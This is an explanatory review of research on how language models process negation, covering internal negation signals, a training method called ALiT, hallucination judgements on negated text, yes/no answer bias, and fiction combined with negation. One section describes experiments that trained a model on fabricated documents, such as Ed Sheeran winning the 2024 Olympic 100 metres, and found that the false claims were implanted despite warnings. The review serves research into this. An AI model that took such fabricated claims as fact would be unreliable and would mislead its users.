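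Adding "not" to a question changed the model's activations at the last position in a similar direction, whatever the question was about. The average cosine similarity between the individual changes and their mean was 0.853, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. It indicates to the later layers that the question contains "not", but it does not appear to specify the new answer.

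To test whether the signal affects the answer, they subtracted it from the numbers at the last position of the negated prompt. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. For example, the model said "Madrid" even though the question still contained "not". At a neighbouring layer, the model gave the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they subtracted nothing.

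The effect was much less consistent in other models. At the layers chosen for comparison, subtracting the signal raised the share from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, but left it at almost 20% in Llama 3.1 8B. These were not the most effective layers for every model, and Llama's answer preferences responded most at a much earlier layer. The 48.6% figure is therefore good evidence about how Gemma 3 12B handles "not" but a poor estimate for language models in general.

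#### The original answer becomes harder to retrieve

After the signal arrives, some attention heads give less weight to the word that leads to the original answer (here, "Spain"). One head gave such words 36.3% of its attention in plain questions but only 8.6% in successfully negated ones. Restoring this head's earlier contribution made the original answer slightly more likely. Restoring the full output of five heads that "not" strongly affected moved the preference 21.4% of the way back toward the original answer, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads.

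#### The kind of answer stays the same

Other heads give more weight to words like "the capital of". Their output makes many cities more likely as answers without consistently favouring one. In a question about colour, one head's output favoured words such as "color" and "pigment". When the researchers removed outputs like these, answers of the right kind became less likely in general. This explains why models seldom gave unrelated answers.

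#### A favourite takes over

The new answer depends largely on neurons, small units that process the numbers at one position. The researchers estimate that 1% of the neurons in the later layers accounted for 39.7% of the shift towards the new answer. Restoring 256 of these neurons to the values they had when the question didn't contain "not" moved the preference 24.7% of the way back to the original answer, while restoring random neurons moved it 0.1%.

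These neurons tended to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differed, so they did not reliably avoid the answer that the question excluded. This fits the failures on favourite answers. The results suggest that much of the neurons' effect comes from suppressing the original answer, although the researchers describe them as promoting an alternative. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" made the original answer much less likely and the alternative slightly less likely.

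### Why a confident answer survives

This process could lead to more repetition when a model is confident. As a made-up example, suppose that "not" always lowers the score of "Madrid" by 3 and raises the score of "Paris" by 2.

| | Score for "Madrid" | Score for "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident, plain question | 8 | 4 | "Madrid" |
| Less confident, with "not" | 5 | 6 | "Paris" |
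| More confident, plain question | 10 | 4 | "Madrid" |
| More confident, with "not" | 7 | 6 | "Madrid" |

In this process, greater certainty that Madrid is the capital makes Madrid harder to exclude, because the same reduction has to overcome a larger lead, whereas a person who is sure of the capital should find it easier to exclude.

The evidence supports part of this account. When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, "not" still reduced the attention head's focus on words like "Spain", but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The difference also appeared among 150 questions that the model got right with some forms of "not" and wrong with others. The model's confidence in its answer to the question without "not" cannot easily explain a difference within the same question, so the strength of the reduction seems to matter apart from confidence.

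The researchers then strengthened the response to "not" in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. Doubling the neurons' response cut the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%, and suppressing the heads as well cut it to 57.6%. Changing random heads and neurons had much less effect.

The experiments gave less support to the idea that models promote the original answer more strongly when they fail. If they did, the attention heads that retrieve the answer should contribute more to it in those cases. These heads contributed less in Gemma 3 4B, and in the other three models the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So although the link between confidence and repetition is well documented, the experiments do not establish that confidence causes repetition.

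#### A competing shortcut

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute more of the errors to the later layers. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, each with a plain version and a negated one (such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a"), and compared the scores of two possible endings. The models scored the right ending higher in 92 to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in 95 to 98% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change which ending scored higher.

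When the researchers disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69%. They reported results for the best cut-off layer in each model, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They concluded that attention heads in these layers promote words that often occur near "amphibian", such as "frog", even when the sentence contains "not".

This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' account, because a correction can fail if it is too weak or if something else strongly opposes it. The studies differ more on where the alternative answer comes from. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama and Mistral often turned a phrase like "not gas" into something close to "solid", so the alternative depended on the excluded word. Yoon and colleagues found that the models' favoured alternatives mostly did not depend on it. The difference may come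 from the test questions, since gas has natural alternatives, whereas Madrid has no opposite.

### Training a stronger response to "not"

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that "not" already causes in these scores and multiplies it by a number β:

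target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

With β = 1, the target matches what the model already does. ALiT increases β until another word leads the original answer by the same margin the original answer had on the plain question. In the example above, the more confident model scored "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 4 on the plain question, a lead of 6. Setting β to 2.4 gives "Madrid" 10 − 2.4 × 3 = 2.8 and "Paris" 4 + 2.4 × 2 = 8.8, so "Paris" now leads by 6. For the less confident model, a β of 1.6 is enough. The method then trains the model towards these targets while penalising changes to its answers on plain questions.

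The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one general-knowledge collection and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a specific alternative; unlikelihood training, which penalises the original answer; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour an alternative over the original.

| Training | Answer changed after "not" | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety of answers |
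|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO taught the model to avoid the original answer, but it often replaced it with something of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning has excellent results in every column except the last, which gives the share of answers other than the most common one for each kind of question. On new questions from the collection used for training, that share was only 8%, so about 92% of the answers for a given kind of question were identical. A model can be right this way without working out what each question excludes. For example, if it answers "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not a country's capital, it will be right for every country except France.

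ALiT avoided most of this, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. But the paper also reports that, after ALiT, the model changed its answer 40.2% of the time when the original was its favourite and 67.1% otherwise. These figures cannot average to 85% or more, so they must come from a different sample or weighting. Both are higher than before training, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

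### True statements that models reject

Adding "not" to a statement should make a true one false and a false one true. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested this with their NegHalu dataset. They took texts that other researchers had labelled as hallucinated or accurate and had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into each to flip its label. GPT-4o then checked each result three times, and the team kept only the 1,950 of 6,257 pairs of original and negated texts that passed every check. They read all 1,950 pairs and corrected a few.

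One text wrongly claimed that Matthew Aylmer, an admiral of the early 18th century, became commander of the British forces in North America in 1783. Adding "not" makes the claim true. The table shows how four small models judged 462 pairs of biographical sentences. Half of the sentences in each version were hallucinated, so a perfect model would label 50% of them as hallucinated.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with "not" | Labelled hallucinated, plain | Labelled hallucinated, with "not" |
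|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 47% | 54% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 46% | 36% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 49% | 25% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 89% | 99% |

All four models rejected more sentences in the negated version, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. If they had ignored "not", they would have labelled the same share of sentences as hallucinated in both versions.

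The pattern was even clearer for Mistral on a set of answers, dialogues and summaries. Before the researchers added "not", it correctly identified 413 of the 600 hallucinated texts and 427 of the 600 accurate ones. Afterwards, it correctly identified 578 of the hallucinated texts but only 39 of the accurate ones. The improvement on hallucinated texts therefore doesn't show that Mistral became better at spotting falsehoods.

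The label for a hallucinated text in this set was "yes", so a preference for the word "no" cannot explain these errors. The models rejected the text even when that meant answering "yes". Some rejections in the question-answering part may have been sensible. For example, "Richard Hawley is not a chef" can be true and still fail to answer a question about which industry Hawley works in. This objection doesn't apply to the biographical sentences, which aren't answers to a question.

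Seo and colleagues tried several remedies with little success. Given four worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, the models judged 46 to 54% of the negated answers, dialogues and summaries correctly. Editing Llama-3's stored facts to include negated ones improved its scores slightly on some tests but made it worse at judging some plain statements.

### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions can distinguish a preference for the word "no" from a tendency to reject statements. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts. A neutral version asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void", while others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question made answers meaning "void" 31% to 203% more common. Braun concludes that models favour "no"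 whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The "disagree" questions do not support that conclusion well. Answering "no" to one means the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. A better comparison is with the model's answers to the plain yes/no question. A model that answers "yes" to 59% of the plain questions should answer "yes" to 41% of the "disagree" ones.

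| Model | "Yes" to the plain question | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" if consistent | Actual "yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

(These percentages are calculated from the counts that Braun reports for 3,394 English questions.)

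Four of the five models said "yes" to "Do you disagree?" more often than their plain answers would imply, the opposite of what a preference for "no" would produce. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, said "yes" equally often to both questions, as if "disagree" meant "agree", although equal totals do not prove that it gave the same answer to each individual question. The other three mostly seem to have become more likely to reject the clause, as the NegHalu models did with texts.

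#### Combining "not" with a premise

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) combined negated wording with premises that steer the answer. In one example, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts, not consumer rights.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | "Yes" |
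| This is not a courts question, correct? | "No" |
| Is this a consumer question? | "No" |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | "Yes" |

Other versions added a premise, as in "Given the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently, is this a consumer question?" Such premises are usually accurate, so accepting them is not a mistake in the way that accepting Napoleon's telephone is, but they draw attention to misleading details. The yes/no part of the benchmark has 37,294 questions about 594 situations in law, finance and medicine. "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

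Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters scored between 52.4 and 61.0%, barely better than giving the same answer every time. None of them got every version right for even one situation. This is less worrying than the low averages, because each situation had at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all 54 right for only about 6% of situations.

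Most of the models did better when the right answer was "yes". Mistral 7B got every "yes" question right for 30.8% of the situations, but there was no situation for which it got every "no" question right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19.2% and 0.3%, while the two Phi models did slightly better when the right answer was "no". Ending a question with "correct?" may invite agreement, and the ambiguity of "no" after a negated statement may have added errors. Kim and colleagues averaged these results over questions with and without premises, so we can't tell from them whether "not" causes more trouble when the question also has a misleading premise.

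Their multiple-choice questions isolate the effect of the premises, but don't use "not". When a question already named a wrong option, adding a premise in favour of that option changed average accuracy by only −2 to +8 percentage points, so naming the wrong option seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy.

### How one weakness can produce both errors

A model seems to ignore "not" when it repeats "Madrid", and to overreact to it when it rejects a true negated statement. Both errors could happen if the model treats "not" as a general cue for a different or negative answer, without working out how it changes the meaning of the particular statement.

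Suppose d measures how strongly a model favours "true" over "false" for a plain statement, with negative numbers meaning it favours "false". Applying "not" correctly would change d to −d. If "not" only shifts the model towards "false" by a fixed amount c, d becomes d − c. The table uses c = 2.

| Plain statement (d) | Correct result with "not" (−d) | Result of a fixed push (d − 2) | What happens |
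|---|---|---|---|
| 5, "true" | −5, "false" | 3, "true" | Wrongly repeats "true" |
| 1, "true" | −1, "false" | −1, "false" | Right |
| −1, "false" | 1, "true" | −3, "false" | Wrongly repeats "false" |

A fixed push toward "false" can change a verdict from "true" to "false" but never the reverse, so verdicts across many statements shift toward "false". In an open question, "false" isn't an option, so the push has to make another answer more likely than the original. If the push is too weak, the model repeats its original answer.

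Two findings fit this explanation. The negation signal in Gemma pointed in a similar direction for very different questions, and the NegHalu models shifted towards rejection instead of reversing their judgments. Seo and colleagues likewise suggest that models treat "not" more as an ordinary word than as a logical operation. But the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and none of these studies traced both errors to the same internal signal. The preference for "yes" in *Framing QA* suggests that the rest of the wording can outweigh any such effect.

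Models can also give an unwarranted "no" when the question doesn't contain "not". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) links negative bias to the yes/no format itself, which a later section discusses.

If the word "not" does shift a model toward answering "no" by the same amount whatever the question, the model could answer "no" to "Did Napoleon's telephone not ring on the morning of Waterloo?" without considering whether he had a telephone. A lenient grader would accept that answer. After the story in which the telephone rings at dawn, the same shift would make the model less likely to answer that it did ring.

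## Fiction and negation together

The question "In the story, did Napoleon's telephone not ring on the morning of Waterloo?" has both a fictional frame and negated wording. No known experiment adds both to the same questions with false or unverifiable premises, in either base or instruction-tuned models. Estimates of the combined effect therefore have to rely on partial tests. Most of these use invented names instead of a story, and several put the negation in a passage or statement instead of the question.

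### How to measure a combined effect

A full test would need four versions of each question. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Without "not" | With "not" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world question | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| In-story question | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| Effect of the story | −10 points | −30 points | |

The story alone costs 10 points and "not" alone costs 20. If the two effects simply added up, the model would score 80 − 10 − 20 = 50% on the in-story question with "not". It scores 30%, and the missing 20 points are the interaction:

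interaction = (30 − 70) − (60 − 80) = −40 − (−20) = −20

Adding "not" lowers the score by an average of 30 points across both rows, but the drop is twice as large inside the story as outside it.

A program that prints "no" every time can also produce an interaction. On the four Napoleon questions, a marker who assumes that "not" reverses the expected word passes the program only on the plain real-world question and the negated in-story one, so the interaction is (100 − 0) − (0 − 100) = 200 points, the largest possible. The lenient marker passes it on both real-world questions and fails it on both in-story ones, so the interaction is zero and the story seems to lower the score by 100 points.

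Researchers can prevent this by making "no" the right answer to half the questions in each of the four groups, so that the program always scores 50%. But a model may say "no" automatically in only one group. For example, a model might do this for 80% of the plain questions about invented things and answer every other question correctly. It would get half of that 80% and all of the remaining 20% right, scoring 60% in that group and 100% in the other three. The interaction would be (100 − 60) − (100 − 100) = 40 points. Negation would seem to help with fiction, although it only stopped the model from automatically saying "no".

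### Invented sports and the word "implausible"

Something similar happened in the study closest to the four-way design, *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), which tested 31 models on short arguments. One prompt asked whether "Judy Tate was safe at first" is plausible, then stated that Tate plays "turboglide" and that getting out at first happens in turboglide. The model only had to finish with "yes" or "no". In other prompts, the player and the action belonged to different sports, and the expected answer was "no". The researchers acknowledge that the answer in those cases is strictly unknown, but their prompts told the models to say "no", so some of the correct "no" answers stand in for "I don't know".

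The researchers created the negated version by replacing "plausible" with "implausible", or by using one of nine similar pairs such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable". This is lexical negation, in which a prefix negates the word. They also wrote arguments about occupations, including the invented "chronoarchaeor". In every condition, about half the right answers were "no". Each question followed three worked examples about real people and sports.

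| Model | Real, "plausible" | Real, "implausible" | Invented, "plausible" | Invented, "implausible" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.6% | 91.1% | 66.6% | 91.3% | +32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 86.1% | 59.3% | 65.6% | +18.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 95.3% | +0.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 70.9% | +12.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.1% | 97.4% | 74.9% | 78.7% | +5.5 |
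| BLOOM | 99.6% | 63.7% | 91.7% | 52.2% | −3.6 |

(The interactions and most of the accuracies are calculations from the paper's results for sports and occupations. The paper doesn't specify which tasks the second column covers, but models that nearly always answered "no" scored about 48.3% there, which is what a constant "no" would score on these two tasks together.)

GPT-4 has the largest interaction. When the question used "plausible", it answered "no" 52% of the time for real things and 85.5% for invented ones, and this automatic "no" caused most of the errors. The interaction therefore doesn't show that "implausible" helped GPT-4 reason about invented sports. In a smaller run with worked examples that were also about invented things, its accuracy on the "plausible" questions rose to 99.8%, so it could already follow the argument.

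Using both wordings also helps to show why a model answers "no". A model that rejects unfamiliar statements should answer "no" when asked if they are plausible and "yes" when asked if they are implausible, whereas a model that favors the word "no" should answer "no" to both questions.

| Model, on invented things | "No" to "plausible" | "No" to "implausible" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 13% |
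| BLOOMZ | 99% | 99% |
| LLaMA-65B | 47% | 52% |

GPT-3.5 rejected the statements under either wording. BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, almost always answered "no", whether asked if a statement was plausible or implausible. Those answers make little sense as judgements and suggest a preference for the word "no". The worked examples changed along with the wording, so they may account for part of the contrast.

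In another condition, the worked examples used "plausible" and only the final question used "implausible". On the sports questions, LLaMA-30B scored 4.9%, while the much smaller LLaMA-7B scored 49.5%. LLaMA-7B answered "no" every time, so its higher score doesn't show that the question affected its answers. LLaMA-30B's score was too low to be likely by chance. It must have correctly identified whether the sports matched in nearly every case and then answered as if the question still said "plausible". GPT-4, the best model of the time, scored 66.6% in this condition, so it also often missed the "im-" prefix.

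Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. When the prompt used "plausible" about invented things, accuracy fell from 91.7% in BLOOM to 53.1% in its tuned version, BLOOMZ, but rose from 52.8% in OPT-30B to 79.2% in its tuned version, OPT-IML-30B. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a LLaMA model tuned for conversation, both scored about 75%. With "implausible", tuning lowered accuracy by 5 points in BLOOM and 7 in OPT-30B, while Vicuna scored 8 points higher than LLaMA.

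### Invented people in passages with "not", "might" and "if"

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, put the negation in a passage and left the question unchanged. They took 50 simple factual questions that ChatGPT could already answer, including what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and replaced the real names with invented ones. Each question had a one-sentence passage, which they changed in five ways, giving 50 examples of each kind. For the passages below, the question was always "What did the Zogloxians fight for?"

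| Passage | Right answer | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | "Women's rights" | Nearly perfect |
| The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | "None" | Well, except Mixtral |
| It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | "None" | Most did worse, especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral |
| The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | "None" | Very poorly |
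| If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, ... | "None" | Poorly |
| If ..., the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | "None" | Poorly |

The prompts included an instruction to reply "None" if the passage didn't contain the answer, so "None" is a form of abstention. The question presupposes that the Zogloxians fought for something, but none of the five altered passages establishes that. The premise is therefore unverifiable, and the answer "women's rights" is a hallucination.

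The models were two versions of GPT-3.5 (called "ChatGPT" in the paper), GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B Chat and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, all instruction-tuned and now several generations old. The researchers found that 94.64% of ChatGPT's wrong answers to the altered passages ignored the alteration and treated the passage as a plain statement. Given "If Napoleon had owned a telephone, it would have rung at dawn" and asked when his telephone rang, many of these models would probably have answered "at dawn".

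The unaltered passages serve as controls. The models scored nearly perfectly on them, which rules out the possibility that they were declining to answer every question. Their good scores with "did not" suggest that the models did process the negation.

#### When the passage is about real people

Basmov and colleagues gave the same five treatments to true and false passages about real people and things. The experiment therefore varies both whether the content is invented and whether it is negated, but it compares invented names with real ones rather than a story with the real world.

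With simple negation, the kind of content made little difference. All the models did best on the invented passages and generally a little worse on both kinds of real ones. The kind of content mattered far more with "might" and "if", where the models were least likely to abstain when the passage mentioned something true. For example, one passage stated that Ryan Reynolds would have been married to Scarlett Johansson in 2012 if his romantic choices had been different, and a model gave her name as his wife. Every model except LLaMA 2 abstained most often when the passage mentioned something false.

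The researchers' check of 2,880 responses suggests that this last result does not come from careful reading. The same models tended to abstain even when a passage plainly asserted a falsehood, such as that the Deutsche Mark is Germany's currency now. Abstaining is a mistake in that case because the passage answers the question, and it accounted for 93% of the errors on plain false passages. Basmov and colleagues describe such models as often "right for the wrong reasons". A model that replies "None" to "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now" might be doing so because the statement conflicts with what it learned in training, not because of the word "may".

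Negation led to a different mistake. When a passage denied something false, the models often gave the real-world answer, and these answers made up 69% of the errors on such passages. A model told that the Deutsche Mark is not Germany's currency may answer "the euro", which is true but appears nowhere in the passage. The researchers' working hypothesis is that when a model classifies a passage as not answering the question, it falls back on its parametric knowledge. That knowledge would contain nothing about an invented name such as the Zogloxians, so the model would abstain. This would explain why the models handled negation best when the names were invented.

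Telling the models to rely only on the passage improved their scores considerably, and then having them check whether the passage supported their answer helped most of them further. Even so, hypotheticals ("might" and "if") remained harder than simple negation ("not"). With 50 examples per condition, small differences between the models don't mean much, but this gap appeared in all of them.

### Invented worlds and invented statements

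Yoon and colleagues included two collections about invented worlds, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, in their test of recent models. The table shows how often each model changed its answer when "not" was added to a question it had answered correctly, so a higher rate is better.

| Model | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.4% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1% | 42.9% |
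| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% | 32.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 65.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.1% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 34.9% |

The averages are 56% and 34%. Since both collections concern invented worlds, the invention itself cannot explain a gap of 22 points.

For the same reason, comparing these rates with those for the real-world collections would not isolate the effect of fiction. The questions about invented worlds test reasoning, while those in the two general-knowledge collections test recall, and they ask about different things. Each rate also covers only the questions the model first answered correctly, and these may be easier in one collection than in another. A controlled test would keep the facts and the reasoning the same and change only the names.

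Khatun and Brown tested another kind of reversal. In one prompt, the user believes a statement is true and asks "Do you think I am right?", and in another, the user believes the same statement is false. A consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Llama 2's 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models and the base model Mistral-7B mostly failed the "false" version in every category of statement, including fiction, answering as if the user had said "true". Text-davinci-003 seemed to interpret both prompts correctly but tended to agree with the user each time, while GPT-4 mostly got both right. The researchers reported no error rates for these patterns. They also gave Mistral-7B eight worked examples and the other models none, so the study cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

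Existing collections of statements would allow a more precise test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote 876 statements about invented cities without "not" and 876 with it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* added fictional statements in both forms, including 1,224 word definitions in each, and tested base and chat-tuned models. That study combines both forms when it reports how often models abandoned true statements, so those rates can't show whether fiction and negation interact. Researchers could separate the two forms without writing new statements.

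Tests that combine fiction and negation would have to define what counts as a right answer. Both studies class an invented statement as neither true nor false, whether or not it contains "not", much as Strawson would. They would therefore mark a model wrong for answering "true" to "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate", although the sentence is true on one of Russell's readings because there is no such city.

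### Training on text labelled false or fictional

In all these tests, the invented content and the negation were in the prompt. The results can be much worse when models encounter them in training. *Negation Neglect* (2026) describes experiments with six fabricated claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The researchers generated documents that presented each claim as true, then opened and closed each document with several sentences warning that the claim was false. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on these documents and asked it 50 questions to test whether it treated the claim as true.

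| What the model had seen | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None of the documents | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

The model mostly followed the warnings when they were in its prompt, but training on the same documents taught it the claims almost as well as training on documents without warnings. Putting a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned a claim made little difference. Adding the true facts, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the rate to 39.9%.

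The position of the negation mattered a great deal. When the researchers wrote new documents with the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. After reading many times that Holloway is not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. This resembles BERT's "Birds cannot fly", where the model still associated "birds" with "fly" despite the negation.

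The study also tested claims labelled as fiction. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 12.0% before training to over 97% afterwards. Three other kinds of label were no better at preventing belief, including one that gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. The study tested fiction labels and denials separately, so the results don't show whether the two interact. Any interaction may be small, since neither kind of label prevented much belief by itself.

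These results are less encouraging than those of *Believe It or Not*, in which warnings did weaken belief in egregious falsehoods. The newer study generated its documents differently, which may have made the false beliefs stronger. Stories in the training data do not always create false beliefs. Qwen3-8B almost always classed famous fictional things as fictional. One likely reason is that reviews and encyclopedia articles describe Hogwarts as a place in a series of novels, whereas the documents about Sheeran described an ordinary sporting event and relied on a label to correct the claim.

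The researchers attribute the effect to a tendency for models to settle, during training, on treating the claim as true. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents that described a 2015 eruption of Vesuvius and carried warnings about the claim, together with sample answers that denied the eruption. The model learned to deny it, but soon began to affirm it again when they removed the sample answers and continued training on the documents.

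Such training could also make premise-checking fail. If a model trained on these documents were asked how Ed Sheeran celebrated winning the 100 metres, it could check the premise against its parametric knowledge and wrongly conclude that it is true.

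## Why models answer no when they lack knowledge

Suppose a test has 50 questions with false premises, such as "Did Napoleon's telephone ring on the morning of Waterloo?", and 50 control questions with true premises, such as "Did Napoleon's artillery fire on the day of Waterloo?" The answer key has "no" for every false-premise question and "yes" for every control. The testers then ask all 100 questions again, starting each with "Is it false that", and swap every answer in the key. The table shows the scores of a model that always answers "no".

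| Wording | False-premise questions | Control questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| "Is it false that ...?" | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |

On a test made up only of false-premise questions, a model that answers "no" to every question would get either a perfect score or zero, depending on how the questions are worded.

A less extreme tendency to answer "no" is harder to detect. Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions in each half correctly and answers "no" to the rest. In the original wording, it gets all 50 false-premise questions right and 30 of the 50 controls. Twenty of its correct answers on false premises come from this default "no", but its score is the same as if it had recognized every false premise.

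In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measure accuracy separately on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", then report the lower of the two, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models they tested beat chance on this measure. Most favoured one word whatever the logic of the question, but some favoured "yes" and others "no", so any explanation of negative bias has to allow for models that favour "yes".

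### Measuring a lean towards "no"

The most detailed study of the link between negative bias and missing knowledge is *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. It starts from a difference in accuracy called delta:

Δ = accuracy on questions with the answer "no" − accuracy on questions with the answer "yes"

The always-"no" model has a delta of 1 in both wordings, and the model that knows 60% of the answers has a delta of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A model that makes the same number of mistakes in each direction has a delta of 0.

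A positive delta could mean that the model believes too many statements are false, or that it favours the word "no". To separate these, the researchers asked each question in two formats. The yes/no format required the word "yes" or "no". The multiple-choice format offered two written-out options, one equivalent to "yes" and one to "no", so a model could give the negative answer without producing the word. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two deltas:

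negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in yes/no format − Δ in multiple-choice format)

For example, the researchers gave GPT-4o 98 trivia questions of a kind it had declined to answer when asked openly.

| Format | Right when the answer was "no" | Right when the answer was "yes" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 43 of 49 | 24 of 49 | 0.388 |
| Multiple choice | 40 of 49 | 46 of 49 | −0.122 |

(The deltas come from the paper. The counts are estimates worked back from its accuracy scores.)

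The score is ½ × (0.388 + 0.122) = 0.255. On about 22 of the 49 questions whose correct answer was "yes", GPT-4o picked the right option in multiple choice but answered "no" in the yes/no format.

The negative bias score measures the effect of the answer format, not how often a model wrongly answers "no". On one set of multi-step questions, Mistral-7B had a delta of 0.554 in the yes/no format and 0.387 in multiple choice. It leaned heavily towards the negative answer in both, but its negative bias score was only 0.08. On medical questions, GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" in both formats but scored 0.15 because the lean was weaker in the yes/no format. Both deltas are therefore worth reading alongside the score.

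### Sorting questions by what the model knows

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on seven sets of questions about general knowledge and medicine. Before measuring bias, they sorted the questions separately for each model, based on the knowledge it seemed to have.

For the three collections that already consisted of yes/no questions, the model reasoned in writing and then chose between a statement, its denial and "I don't know". The researchers shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the model chose consistently. The other four collections had questions with short factual answers. The model answered these without a list of options and was told to reply "Unanswerable" if it didn't know. GPT-4o then checked each reply against the answer key.

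This sorted the questions into three groups, according to whether the model had correct, incorrect or no relevant knowledge. GPT-4o then turned the short-answer questions into yes/no questions. It used the true answer to write questions whose correct answer was "yes", and an invented wrong answer to write questions whose correct answer was "no".

| Model | Correct knowledge | Incorrect knowledge | No relevant knowledge |
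|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

(These are negative bias scores, calculated from the average deltas that the paper reports.)

In all four models, the score was lowest where the model had correct knowledge and highest where it had none. Qwen came closest to always answering "no". On multi-step questions for which it had no knowledge, its delta in the yes/no format was 0.971, so it answered "no" to nearly all of them.

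Mistral is an exception to the overall bias, although its scores follow the same order. The paper reports that the score was positive for 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and collection in the no-knowledge group, which would be 24, but its results table shows 23. Four of the five exceptions in the table are Mistral's. GPT-4o is probably much larger than Mistral but had a stronger bias, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

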